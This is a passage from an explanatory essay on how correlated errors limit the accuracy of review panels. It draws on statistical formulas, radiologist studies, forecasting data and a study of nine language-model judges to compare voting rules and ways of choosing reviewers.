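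Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups are more accurate if cases that voters are likely to get right are common enough. For example, cases that a voter has a 70% chance of getting right must be at least as common as cases where the chance is 30%. Even then, accuracy levels off below 100% if some cases mislead most people.

Copying sets a similar limit. Suppose every reviewer is right 80% of the time when judging alone, but sometimes copies the same leader, who is also right 80% of the time. A very large panel will outvote the leader's mistakes only if its members copy less than 37.5% of the time. A thousand reviewers who copy half the time are therefore right about as often as the leader alone.

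### The effective number of reviewers

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied experts whose estimates have correlated errors. They showed that a group of such experts is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If *k* reviewers are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation *r*, then:

effective number of reviewers = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

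The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance of the error by *n*. If the errors of *k* estimates correlate at *r*, averaging them multiplies the variance by (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. Setting this equal to 1/*n* and solving for *n* gives the effective number of independent estimates. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*.

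| Error correlation | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Reviewers A and B, whose misses had a correlation of 0.52 in the earlier example, count as 1.3 independent reviewers. Any number of reviewers whose misses were that correlated would count as fewer than two.

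Adding forecasters also brought quickly diminishing returns when thirteen people forecast *Time* magazine's advertising pages. Ashton and Ashton (1985), in *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, averaged the forecasts of every possible group. The typical error was 10.5% for one person, 8.9% for two, 7.7% for five and 7.2% for all thirteen, so averaging five people's forecasts gave 85% of the improvement that averaging all thirteen did.

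The formula is only a rough guide to majority voting, because a vote is not an average. In the example with easy and hard items, the error correlation is about 0.43, so nine reviewers have an effective number of 2.0, and their majority is right only 63% of the time. If nine reviewers who are each right 70% of the time all took their verdict from one shared source on 43% of items and judged the rest independently, their error correlation and effective number would be the same, but their majority would be right 81% of the time. The formula shows how soon extra reviewers stop adding much, but finding out how accurate a vote will be requires testing the vote itself.

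### When a weaker reviewer is the better addition

The effective number treats all reviewers as equally accurate, so it can't settle whether to add a strong reviewer who resembles the existing ones or a weaker one who doesn't. The psychologist Robin Hogarth addressed this choice in 1978. Broomell and Budescu give his equation, which measures accuracy by how closely estimates correlate with the truth:

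accuracy of the average = *v* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*))

Here *v* is the average accuracy of the *k* experts, and *c* is the average correlation between their estimates.

Suppose an engineer's estimates of how long bridges will last have an accuracy of 0.6. One candidate for a second opinion is equally accurate, but their estimates correlate with the first engineer's at 0.8. Averaging the two gives an accuracy of 0.63. Another candidate has an accuracy of only 0.5, but their estimates correlate with the first engineer's at 0.3. Averaging these two gives 0.68, so the weaker candidate is the better choice, as they would be with any accuracy above 0.42. If their accuracy is below about 0.37, the first engineer does better alone.

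Part of *c* comes from accuracy rather than from shared error. The estimates of two engineers who each have an accuracy of 0.6 will correlate at 0.36 even if they are conditionally independent, and the average of many such estimates would come very close to the truth. If the estimates correlated at 0.8, the accuracy of the average could never exceed 0.67, however many engineers there were.

### Nine language models and two votes

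In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective number to a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

The average error correlation between the nine models was 0.391, so together they amounted to 2.18 independent votes. The first five already provided about 1.96, and no number of similar models could provide more than about 2.6. The errors were this correlated even though the models came from seven families, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

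The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best. On three other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5, 2.5 and 2.8 points. For six of the nine models, removing just that model would have made the original panel slightly more accurate.

Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 9% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

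Kohli estimates that the panel would have been right 94% of the time if the models had made the same kinds of mistakes independently, which is 22 points above its actual accuracy. More complex ways of combining the votes closed little of this gap. Giving more weight to the more accurate models added 0.2 points. Across all four sets of questions, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap. A method that used the correlations between models closed 21% on one set but reduced accuracy on another. If all nine models make the same mistake, no weighting of their votes can correct it.

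According to Kohli, shared difficulty explains only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the sentence pairs. This estimate is probably too low, because the study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so a question that people find easy and every model finds hard would count as easy.

People seemed much more independent, with an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 depending on the questions. This comparison probably overstates their independence. It used answers from ten people but nine models, which raises the people's number slightly. More importantly, the right answer was whatever most of these same people chose, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. Faulty reference answers could also inflate the models' overlap.

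### When a panel beats its best member

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used separate readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. They drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and combined each group's verdicts by computer. On average, a group's majority verdict found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the best radiologist in that group. The gains levelled off at about nine radiologists.

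These radiologists' errors were not independent either. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76% of women with cancer for more tests and 34% of women without it. If five such radiologists had made independent errors, a simple majority would have recalled 91% of women with cancer and 21% of the others. Real groups of five did worse. They could recall 86% of women with cancer at the average radiologist's false alarm rate, or reduce false alarms to 23% at the average radiologist's miss rate.

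Independence doesn't explain why the radiologists' panel beat its best member and the models' panel didn't. The radiologists' errors may have overlapped less than the models' errors, but Wolf and colleagues don't report how correlated the radiologists' errors were. They suggest that pooling filters out errors that only some radiologists make, and that radiologists have experience with different kinds of cases. People also make mistakes that they wouldn't repeat on another day, and colleagues can outvote those. Kohli ran the models on a setting that removes most random variation, so the models' errors were probably more systematic.

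Differences in ability matter too. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, even when their errors are independent. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a follow-up with more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. Groups beat their best member only if their members were similarly accurate. Kurvers and colleagues later found the same for spinal scans. Differences in ability can't fully explain the result for Kohli's panel, since its members' accuracy on the sentence pairs ranged only from 64% to 72%.

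Relying on the best reviewer can be more accurate than averaging a panel, but it requires knowing in advance who that is. The best of the *Time* forecasters had an error of 3.9%, compared with 7.2% for the average of all thirteen. Ashton and Ashton tried two ways of weighting the forecasters without using their results. Weighting them by seniority was worse than treating everyone equally, but weighting them by an experienced executive's guess at who would be accurate brought the error below 6%. A panel is the safer choice for someone with no such knowledge. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that pooled diagnoses from groups of non-specialists were more accurate than those of individual specialists in the relevant field.

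### How many reviewers must object

A panel also needs a rule for turning its verdicts into a decision. Suppose three reviewers check 1,000 items, of which 100 contain an error. Each reviewer misses 30% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct items. The table compares fully independent reviewers with reviewers who all give the same verdict on 40% of items, for example because they rely on the same source.

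| Reject the item if | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, overlapping | False alarms, overlapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The only reviewer objects | 30 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Any of three objects | 3 | 244 | 14 | 182 |
| At least two of three object | 22 | 25 | 25 | 51 |
| All three object | 66 | 1 | 51 | 37 |

Rejecting work when any reviewer objects leaves the fewest errors, but this rule depends most on independence. When reviewers' errors overlap, it leaves five times as many errors as calculated for independent reviewers.

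Majority voting mainly reduces false alarms. With overlapping reviewers, it cuts false alarms from 90 to 51 but catches only five more errors than one reviewer. An organisation that adds two reviewers to catch more errors and then uses a majority vote has therefore wasted most of the money it spent on them. Letting any reviewer stop the work would catch about 11 more errors than a majority vote and raise about 131 more false alarms, so it is worth doing if a miss is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

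Rejecting work only when all three reviewers object misses more errors than using one reviewer. This rule makes sense only if wrongly rejecting work does far more harm than missing an error.

Wolf and colleagues also tested rules between these extremes, which require a set share of the panel to object. They explain that this threshold should lie between the rate at which reviewers reject correct work and the rate at which they catch errors. A majority threshold is therefore too high if each reviewer misses most errors, as the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers did. Suppose nine independent reviewers each catch any given error 30% of the time and wrongly object to a correct passage 5% of the time. If a majority had to object, the panel would catch only 10% of the errors. If two objections were enough, it would catch 80% and object to 7% of the correct passages.

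### Adding reviewers only in doubtful cases

Most items don't need a large panel. Wolf and colleagues suggest that two radiologists could read each mammogram separately, with more called in only if they disagree. This saves a lot of time, but if both miss the same cancer, they agree and nobody else looks at the scan.

The same limit showed up when Rao and Callison-Burch combined the two kinds of automated judge they compared in September and October 2026. A decision model graded every item and passed the ones it was least sure about to a language model. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision model, so using them only for doubtful items saved money. But the combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the right answers to choose which items to pass on. Stronger language models didn't increase the gain.

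Such an arrangement can be more accurate than its second judge only on items that the first judge keeps and gets right but the second would have got wrong. There were few of these, because the two kinds of judge mostly made the same mistakes. An organisation that wants to save money this way should also send the second reviewer a random sample of the first reviewer's confident verdicts, to reveal errors that the second doesn't share.

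### The best team or the most varied one

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a varied team can outperform a team of the best individuals. In their simulations, simple programs looked for the highest number on a long circular list. Each program had its own pattern of steps, and when one got stuck, the next carried on from there. Teams drawn at random tended to do better than teams of the programs that had scored highest alone, because those programs searched in similar ways and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect.

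The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from its assumptions. One assumption is that whenever a searcher gets stuck short of the best answer, another searcher in the pool can improve on it. A large enough random team will include that other searcher, while the team of the best searchers, drawn from an enormous pool, ends up consisting of copies of a single searcher. The theorem therefore compares a team that contains every kind of searcher with a team that contains only one kind, so it is unsurprising that the random team does better.

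Thompson is right that this doesn't show that variety beats ability in general. But teams of clones are common in automated review, where someone can easily run the best model nine times. Good reviewers can also be alike without being clones. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the resulting seven had an effective number of 1.93, compared with an average of 2.09 for all possible groups of seven.

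Hong and Page's searchers also have an advantage over a voting panel, because they all recognise a better answer when one of them finds it. Reviewers have the same advantage when an objection is easy to confirm, for example that a sum doesn't add up. A varied team is then worth having even if some members are fairly weak, because only one of them has to notice the error. If nine reviewers simply vote, the eight who miss the error will outvote the one who notices it.

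Someone with a list of known errors can build a team one reviewer at a time, starting with the reviewer who misses the fewest. They then add whoever catches the most of the remaining errors, after checking how many false alarms that reviewer raises. Suppose the best reviewer misses 20 errors. A similar colleague would catch five of them, and a reviewer who is weaker overall but works differently would catch 12. The weaker reviewer should come next, which leaves eight errors. If the colleague would catch only one of those, a third reviewer may not be worth adding.
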